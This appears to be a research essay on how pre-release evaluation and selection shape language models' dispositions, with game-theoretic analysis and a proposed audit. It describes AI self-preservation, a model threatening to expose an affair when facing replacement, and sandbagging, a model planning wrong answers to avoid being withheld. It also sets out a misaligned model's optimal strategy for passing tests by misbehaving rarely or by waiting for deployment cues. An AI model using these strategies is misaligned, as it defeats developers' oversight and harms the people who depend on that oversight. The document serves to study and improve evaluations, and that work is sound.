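How an evaluator scores a model can also determine which decision theory the model appears to follow. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses an agent that chooses whatever will earn it the highest score from an overseer. The overseer scores each act by estimating how well things turned out.

If the overseer can see the outcome, such as how much money the agent won in Newcomb's problem, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. Also knowing the act would not change the overseer's estimate, so the score depends only on the money. To get the best score, an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

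If the overseer sees only the act, the overseer's own decision theory determines what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, an overseer who uses EDT would score one-boxing higher, and one who uses CDT would score two-boxing higher. In both cases the act directly determines the score, so CDT and EDT agents alike do what the overseer's theory recommends. Oesterheld points out that designers who want to leave such judgements to the overseer must have it assign the score before it observes the results.

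Most release tests are of the second kind, because evaluators grade an answer without waiting to see its effects. Selection based on revenue or other results after release is closer to the first kind. The proof assumes a single decision by an agent that already understands how the overseer scores it, so it doesn't show what a model will learn from many graded examples.

### Models that cannot tell a test from deployment

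A model can also behave well after release because it thinks it might still be in a test. Suppose the payoffs are again 10 and 2, there is a single test that looks exactly like deployment, and the developer withholds any model that fails it. Suppose also that the model expects to behave well on the other occasion and assigns probability t to this being the test. If it misbehaves, it loses 10 if this is the test and gains 2 if it isn't. A model that follows CDT therefore behaves well if 10t > 2(1 − t), that is, if t > 1/6.

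Neal makes a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. He thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating people's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, a person choosing can't tell whether she is the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into the box. CDT then recommends one-boxing. Simulating a person's thoughts is beyond present technology, but developers can easily run copies of a model.

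#### How often a misaligned model gets through

Kovařík and colleagues work through an example with a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. The developer runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it never writes insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing.

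A strategic assistant would do much better. Suppose it can't distinguish tests from deployment, and that good behaviour after release is worth no more to it than being withheld. If it misbehaves with probability p, it passes with probability (1 − p)^1,000, so it maximises p × (1 − p)^1,000 by choosing p = 1/1,001. It then passes 37% of the time and, if released, introduces about ten vulnerabilities. An assistant that passes still has a 27% chance of being misaligned, but the tests have also led the misaligned assistant to misbehave only rarely.

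Chen and colleagues assume greater misalignment. Their agent gets R from misbehaving after deployment, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets nothing if the developer withholds it. If it must behave well in all N tests, its best strategy is to behave well with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1 and ten tests, that is 45%, and the agent passes only about once in 2,700 attempts. As N grows, the developer catches almost every misaligned agent. The agent can't imitate an aligned one for long, because behaving well most of the time would make deployment worse for it than being withheld.

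In the release model, by contrast, release is worth 10 even to a model that always behaves well. A single test that such a model can't distinguish from deployment would be enough to make it behave well every time. Chen and colleagues likewise find that a developer can discipline an agent perfectly if the agent prefers behaving well in deployment to not being deployed. An evaluator's effect on a model's behavior therefore depends heavily on how much the model values release for its own sake.

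Good behaviour under this kind of uncertainty doesn't show which decision theory a model follows. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent carries out the plan that would have been best in advance, and they note that followers of both CDT and EDT can do this. CDT followers do so if they use the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to a possible course of events the more moments it contains that look like the present one. EDT followers do so if they use the self-sampling assumption, which doesn't add that weight.

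#### Whether the developer keeps to its rule

Some of these results require a developer that can commit to a rule. Suppose the developer would profit from deploying even a misaligned agent, as long as it mostly behaved well. The developer would then be tempted to deploy the agent whatever the tests found, and an agent that expected this would have no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues find that, without commitment, testing is worth no more to the developer than the benefit of identifying and withholding misaligned agents.

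An agent that remembers its earlier tests is harder to handle. A developer can keep it unsure whether it is being tested by running a random number of tests, but this helps only if the developer can commit to it. In the last possible round, the agent knows it is deployed and misbehaves. A developer that foresees this will deploy the agent only if it trusted the agent enough before testing. In practice, developers may not keep such commitments. *Agaram 2.5B*, for example, reports waiving a test item from a rule fixed in advance.

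### Evaluation awareness

The argument from uncertainty fails if models can recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.7, which had read that a high score on biology questions would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. That reason for answering honestly would no longer apply after release.

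Selection can produce something similar in organisms that don't reason. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to prevent rapid replication by checking the replication rate during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others. Some weeds have similarly come to look like crops, because farmers pull up the ones they recognise. A developer that repeatedly selects models using a recognisable test can therefore favour ones that behave differently during it, even if none of them plans to deceive anyone.

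Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave full transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others were overseeing it.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Traditional tests |
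|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning says it is an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% on alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 62–76% on alignment tests; as low as 0.84% on others |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The detectors seemed to rely mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When they mistook real use for a test, it was often because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

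The first row shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked directly, which isn't necessarily what it considers while answering. Even so, the gap between the first two rows means that an evaluator who counts only explicit statements will miss most of this ability. The *GPT-5.2* results also include alignment tests in which awareness and metagaming appeared to affect the model's decisions more often than in simulated deployments.

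#### When partial awareness is enough to defeat a test

A model doesn't need to recognise every test. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, a developer can still catch nearly all misaligned agents, provided that any clue an agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. If 1% of 1,000 tests look real, a model that misbehaves whenever a task looks real will misbehave in about ten. A strict gate would catch it, but a gate that allows a few failures might not.

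The result changes if deployment offers a clue that never appears in tests. Kovařík and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that behaves well until it sees such a clue. If the clue is common enough in deployment, waiting for it is the AI's best strategy, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. If clues appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests deployment. The AI may then misbehave whenever it sees no clue, including in tests that lack one, which gives evaluators a chance to catch it.

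Evaluators therefore gain more from making some tests indistinguishable from real use than from making all of them slightly more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own work with the coding tool Claude Code to distinguish two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the task itself causes the suspicion and also occurs in deployment, the model will be suspicious there too, so the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment makes the test less representative, because it disappears after release.

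#### Awareness in other recent models

OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. According to OpenAI, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The company warns that the models may also have become better at recognising evaluations, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In a later post, OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

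Better tests may reduce the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model, Beam, says it is being tested during safety evaluations with how often it says so in deployment. Except on jailbreak tests, the two rates were similar, and Beam's were significantly lower than those of another model, Inkling 1T. On the jailbreak tests, Beam sometimes says the user is attempting a jailbreak, which its developers think may help it resist. This comparison uses only what the model says, so it could miss the kind of recognition that OpenAI's detectors found.

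### How well tests forecast behaviour after release

Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against models' behaviour in real use, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they froze their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They applied the same method retrospectively to earlier releases.

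When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, simulated deployment predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. The comparison method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These figures cover the kinds of disallowed content for which both methods give a forecast. Across all tracked categories, simulated deployment was correct 84% of the time.

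Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Overall, simulated deployment was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor, and it gave the better forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to be that the simulation differed from ChatGPT's real software. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had copied that software perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

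Models that use many tools are harder to simulate because each step depends on files and services outside the conversation. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitator had no extra help, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated work for real work in 11.6% of comparisons. When the imitator had access to the original records, the code and examples of past responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

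Outsiders can't use private conversations, but they can run the same method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases. That is better than chance, but an evaluator with that accuracy would only narrowly exceed the release model's threshold of 0.55.

These percentages measure how well a method forecasts changes in how often known kinds of misbehaviour occur. They don't directly estimate q, the chance of judging correctly whether a particular model would keep to its instructions. Forecasts could be excellent for a model that misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes cases, and that model would still be a breaker. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI therefore considers traditional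 evaluations better for rare but severe dangers, even though models recognise these tests most easily.

#### Checking the evaluator's accuracy

Evaluators can test their own accuracy. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that a regulator give a developer one set of test results, describe a second set of tests that the developer can't run beforehand, and ask the developer to predict whether the model will succeed at each task. If the developer's yes-or-no answers are right only about half the time, it doesn't understand how the model's behaviour carries over to new situations, and the regulator has reason to be more cautious.

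Chan offers no measurements and acknowledges that running more tests might be as useful. Good predictions on the second set would also not show whether a model behaves the same way outside tests. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with behaviour after release is a more informative check of the fourth condition.

### What happens when others can see preferences

Economists have studied how much it matters whether others can observe an agent's dispositions. *Evolution of Preferences* (Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, 2007) models a population whose members meet at random to play a two-person game. Each player acts on its own preferences, but the game's material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

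If players can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient, meaning the players couldn't both earn more by switching to another shared strategy. Suppose everyone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and a few newcomers arrive who like to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else. They earn as much as the others against defectors and more among themselves, so they spread. If players can't see preferences, the newcomers can't recognise one another, and defection is stable. In general, a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning neither player could earn more by changing strategy alone.

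Dekel and colleagues also consider players who sometimes see each other's preferences. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, the results change little if players see preferences almost always rather than always, or almost never rather than never. The one exception is that even a very small chance of seeing preferences can destabilise some inefficient equilibria that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden.

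This supports the idea that selection can favour policy-level behaviour when evaluators see dispositions, and that there is little reason to expect this when they see only a performance. But the theory describes which outcomes can be stable after new preferences have had every chance to appear and spread, and a few bits of selection among similar variants won't take a model line that far. The theory also assumes that players from one population interact with each other, whereas a developer chooses which models to release according to its own aims.

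#### Policies that evaluators dislike

Those aims determine which policies help a model pass the gate. A known readiness to retaliate can benefit an agent, because others will then hesitate to harm it. When the time comes, retaliating may do the agent more harm than good, so it is policy-level behaviour in the same sense as one-boxing. But an evaluator who notices this readiness has good reason to withhold the model. If the evaluator judges correctly with probability 0.8, passing the gate cuts the odds that a model is a retaliator to a quarter of what they were.

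Threats are a similar case. Kovařík and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports that in a test the model threatened to reveal an extramarital affair 84% of the time when it believed that another model would replace it. A policy of making such threats would benefit a model when people give in to them, but safety evaluators treat the threats as a failure. Anthropic still released the model despite this finding.

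Evaluators' resemblance to Newcomb's predictor therefore isn't enough to tell us which decision theory selection favours. Newcomb's predictor pays agents for one-boxing, while a developer may reward one kind of policy-level behaviour and penalise another. An evaluator might approve of a model that keeps its promises after release but reject one that cooperates with its copies, if that cooperation looks like collusion.

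## How to test a real release process for this kind of selection

A developer can find out which way its choices push a disposition by measuring that disposition in the models it dropped as well as the one it kept. Outsiders usually can't do this. Ai2 (2025), the institute behind Olmo 3, notes that all AI laboratories train small models as experiments but rarely share them.

### The audit

1. Before the first choice, write down which behaviour to measure, how to compare the candidates, and what result would count as selection.
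2. Keep the weights of every candidate, rejects included, with its parent, its training stage and every score that anyone saw when choosing. Record waivers and informal judgements too.
3. Once the choices are final, give every candidate the same decision problems, none of which informed a choice.
4. Within each stage, compare the chosen model with the average of all the candidates, and correlate the candidates' behaviour with their scores.
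5. Compare each parent with the average of the candidates trained from it.

The problems in step 3 should make the model act, for example by playing a game against its copy at several payoffs. If candidates' true cooperation rates average about 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, then with roughly 390 answers from each candidate, sampling noise will make up a fifth of the measured variance. Three answers to each of 130 problems, the number of attitude questions in DTBench, would give 390.

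*Large Decision Models* (2026) describes a way to keep such problems separate. The team used validation sets to help choose among variants, and sealed other sets that they read only once, after freezing the variants.

### Separating selection from training

The difference between a released model and its parent has two parts:

released − parent = (candidate average − parent) + (released − candidate average).

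The first bracket is the effect of training, and the second is the effect of the choice. Suppose the parent cooperates with its copy in 62% of games, the 16 candidates trained from it average 55%, and the released model cooperates in 57%. Training lowered cooperation by 7 points and selection raised it by 2. Someone who compared only the parent and the released model would see a 5-point fall and could easily conclude that selection had worked against cooperation.

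In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models with their successors in seven released model lines, each with a base model, an SFT model and a later model trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds, including a public-goods game in which a contribution helps the group but lowers the contributor's own payoff. At the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, and when models could see the last 40 rounds, base models contributed 59.8% of the time, SFT models 43.2% and the later models 42.2%. They calculated the differences within each line before averaging them, so that large differences between model families would not obscure the effect of a training stage.

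They had no rejected candidates to examine, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of selection, but the size of the fall suggests training. If the candidates' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the least cooperative of 16 would lower cooperation by 8.8 points on average, only about half the fall from base to SFT.

A developer who has the rejected checkpoints can also plot behaviour against selection score. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does this for candidates within a training method, ranking them by score and plotting the misalignment rate in each tenth. Most of the curves varied by less than 10 points, so the paper attributes the changes in alignment mainly to how the method labels data. A similarly flat plot for whole models would suggest that choosing by score had little effect on the behaviour.

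### How many candidates it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the two-sided 5% level, an auditor needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)² + 3

independent candidates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The arctanh is Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal.

| Correlation between score and trait | Candidates needed |
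|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.65 | 16 |

The figures in *Power Table for Correlation* differ from these by at most one, and StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation* also gives 47 for a correlation of 0.4.

With 16 candidates and a true correlation of 0.1, the chance of a significant result is only 6.5%, compared with 5% if there were no correlation. To be significant, the measured correlation would have to be at least 0.50 in magnitude, five times the true value, and about 15% of significant results would have the wrong sign.

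Noise raises the number of candidates needed even more. If half the variance in the trait measurement is noise, detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes nearly 1,570 candidates. Shared training history also raises the number needed. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that models disagree less in their predictions the later they branch from a common run. Sixteen variants of one late checkpoint may therefore be equivalent to far fewer than 16 independent candidates.

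### What one laboratory can learn from one release

A developer can measure what happened in a single release using data from that release alone. It can calculate both brackets of the equation above to whatever precision it wants by collecting more answers. With 390 answers, the released model's cooperation rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to establish a 2-point shift. About 9,600 answers would reduce the standard error to half a point, and collecting them would take little compute compared with training a model.

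The developer can also calculate an upper limit on how much selection could have mattered. If 16 candidates have a standard deviation of 1 point on the trait, choosing the one that scores highest on it would gain only about 1.8 points on average. An auditor who finds so little variation can stop there, because no estimate of the correlation would change the conclusion much.

But one release can't show whether the same process would push the trait in the same direction next time. A released model may cooperate 2 points more than the other candidates by chance. Detecting a weak but consistent tendency requires combining records from several releases. A correlation of 0.1 would take about 60 releases to detect, with 16 independent candidates each, and a correlation of 0.3 would take about seven. The auditor should calculate the correlation within each release and then average the results, since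 mixing all the models together would also count differences between companies and generations. The average is only meaningful if the releases used similar scores.

If the records show only which candidate won, and not how the others scored, the same test at a correlation of 0.1 needs roughly 240 releases instead of 60.

### Public models that could stand in

No public suite of models includes the models that a commercial developer rejected, but several include enough independent training runs for researchers to apply a selection rule of their own. For example, they could select the run with the best benchmark score in each group and check whether its behaviour differs from the group's average.

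van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar runs can therefore give quite different answers. Two of the 50 runs were outliers whose loss spiked during training, and an auditor should check that a correlation doesn't depend on such runs. The models are also very weak. All of them were at chance on several harder benchmarks, so asking them about Newcomb's problem would be pointless.

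*DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), is larger, with 1,050 models from 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three seeds. At sizes below 1 billion weights, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the training, which leaves 75 complete runs at the largest size. With these, a researcher could detect a correlation as small as about 0.32 across all the runs, or 0.38 among seeds that share a recipe. A researcher could also test choices between recipes. Ranking recipes by their 150-million-weight models correctly predicts which of two will be better at 1 billion weights about 80% of the time, and the test would check what else that ranking selects. Chang and colleagues built their 150 models from these runs and have published the weights, so models that already answer prompts are available.

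Projects that publish each stage are the best sources for comparing parent checkpoints with their successors. Instella-MoE, like Olmo 3, has public checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the trained Kimi K2.6 checkpoint is also public, so auditors could practise on a model whose drift towards CDT came from training.

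Cost keeps these suites small. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. Results from small models may still be a fair guide to how much large models vary. In the public families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, disagreement between models' next-token predictions fell slowly with size. If the trend continued, models 100 times larger would still disagree 40–58% as much, though dispositions may follow a different trend.

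### A three-arm experiment

An experiment could create the conflict between training and selection deliberately. A team would take the 75 complete *DataDecide* base models, teach them to follow simple instructions, and train them by reinforcement learning to play a prisoner's dilemma against their own copies. By varying seeds and learning rates, it would produce 480 variants and divide them into 30 groups of 16, with no base model appearing twice in a group. It would save each variant before the game training, partway through and near convergence. At each of these points, it would apply three rules to the same 16 variants:

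- With no selection, it picks a variant at random.
- With selection on average payoff, each variant plays its own copies, and the highest earner wins.
- With selection by an evaluator, the evaluator reads the probabilities that each variant gives to its moves in one set of prompts, and keeps the variant it expects to cooperate most in other games. It never sees the payoffs.

All the picks then play new versions of the game.

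The team should run the experiment with two sets of payoffs, both used in the Kimi prompts. When a lone defector earns 2 points, a variant's average payoff rises steadily with its cooperation rate, so the payoff rule and the evaluator favour the same variants. When a lone defector earns 10, the average payoff peaks at 56% cooperation. In a group that cooperates about 80% of the time, the payoff rule should favour less cooperative variants, while the evaluator still favours more cooperative ones.

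| Hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training leaves nothing to select | Near convergence, the picks under all three rules defect equally often |
| Selection on payoff favours the best policy | With 2 points for a lone defector, the highest earners cooperate more than random picks; with 10 points, they are closer to 56% |
| The evaluator works as a Newcomb-like predictor | Its picks cooperate more than random picks in new games, under both sets of payoffs |
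| The evaluator selects only test behaviour | Its picks cooperate more in the prompts it read, but not in new games |

The first two hypotheses could both be right at different times, with selection working partway through training and failing near the end.

If cooperation has a standard deviation of 5 points within groups, picking the highest earner should raise it by up to 8.8 points in the 2-point version, an effect that would be easy to detect with 30 groups. With that many groups, there would also be a more than 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between an evaluator's forecasts and later cooperation. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 240 groups. The experiment would need slightly more groups than these estimates, because the same base models appear in many groups.

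Two controls would help. In the first, every variant in the 2-point version plays a common pool of opponents instead of its own copies. The variants that defect most should then score highest. If the result doesn't reverse, something other than the partner's response is driving the choice. The second control suits a small pilot with the one-parameter learners that Krueger and colleagues used. Their game has a setting, β, for how well immediate and later incentives align, which was −1/2 in the main tests. If β is positive, cooperation is rewarded immediately, and all three arms should end up cooperating.

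The team could test whether the effects of selection last by training new variants from each variant it picks and then choosing again. It would need larger models to learn whether a variant chosen for cooperating with its copies also one-boxes.

### How such a test can mislead

#### Stated views taken for behaviour

Asking a model about its behaviour is a poor substitute for observing it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as refusing too often, and had 151 people rate samples of their behaviour. The correlation between answers and ratings averaged 0.09 and was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also compares different statements within a single model, and finds that for several traits, the more strongly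 a model agreed with a statement, the less its behaviour in matching situations generally reflected it.

To check whether a candidate's answers about itself describe that candidate in particular, an auditor can test whether they predict its behaviour better than other candidates' answers do. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24). If the same happens among candidates, their answers reflect a general idea of how AI models behave and can't show which candidate is more cooperative.

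Liu and colleagues found that the difference in cooperation between SFT models and their successors depended on whether the game was played once or repeatedly. A conclusion based on one-off games may therefore not hold for models that deal with the same partner many times.

#### Evaluation awareness

Awareness of being tested can be mistaken for training drift because it changes between stages. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined Olmo 3 models at four stages. The base models' internal activity already distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations, and the distinction became clearer after SFT and then stayed about the same. In the 32B model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after SFT and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Written signs of awareness were only weakly related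 to the internal signal, so searching the answers for suspicion isn't enough to detect it.

Whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour seems to depend on the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which strengthening or weakening this awareness shifted safety-related behaviour in different directions in different models, and other work in which adding or removing statements of awareness had little effect on answers. Testers can check for an effect by presenting each game twice, once as an obvious test and once as part of ordinary work. If the successor's answers differ more between the two versions than its parent's do, some of the apparent drift comes from awareness.

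#### Missing rejects

Teams tend to delete their worst candidates first, which makes the correlation between score and trait look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the records contain only the top half by score, the correlation among the remaining candidates is about 0.19. Detecting this weaker correlation takes about 225 candidates, compared with 85 for the true one. Signs of deleted candidates include gaps in run numbers, computing bills that the saved models don't account for, and a distribution of scores that stops abruptly at the lower end.

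#### Reused questions

If the developer used the trait questions when choosing, the chosen checkpoint will seem to have an unusual disposition even when it doesn't. If 16 candidates had identical dispositions and each gave 390 answers, luck alone would put the highest scorer about 4.4 points above the average. The auditor can detect this error by measuring again and checking whether the advantage shrinks.

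Chang and colleagues avoided the problem when they looked for the prompts most likely to make each model fail. They chose the prompts using half of a model's answers and measured its failure rate on the other half. An auditor can likewise choose a candidate using half of the answers and measure it on the other half, but this corrects only for luck in sampling the answers. A candidate may also happen to suit the particular questions, and the auditor needs new questions to detect that.
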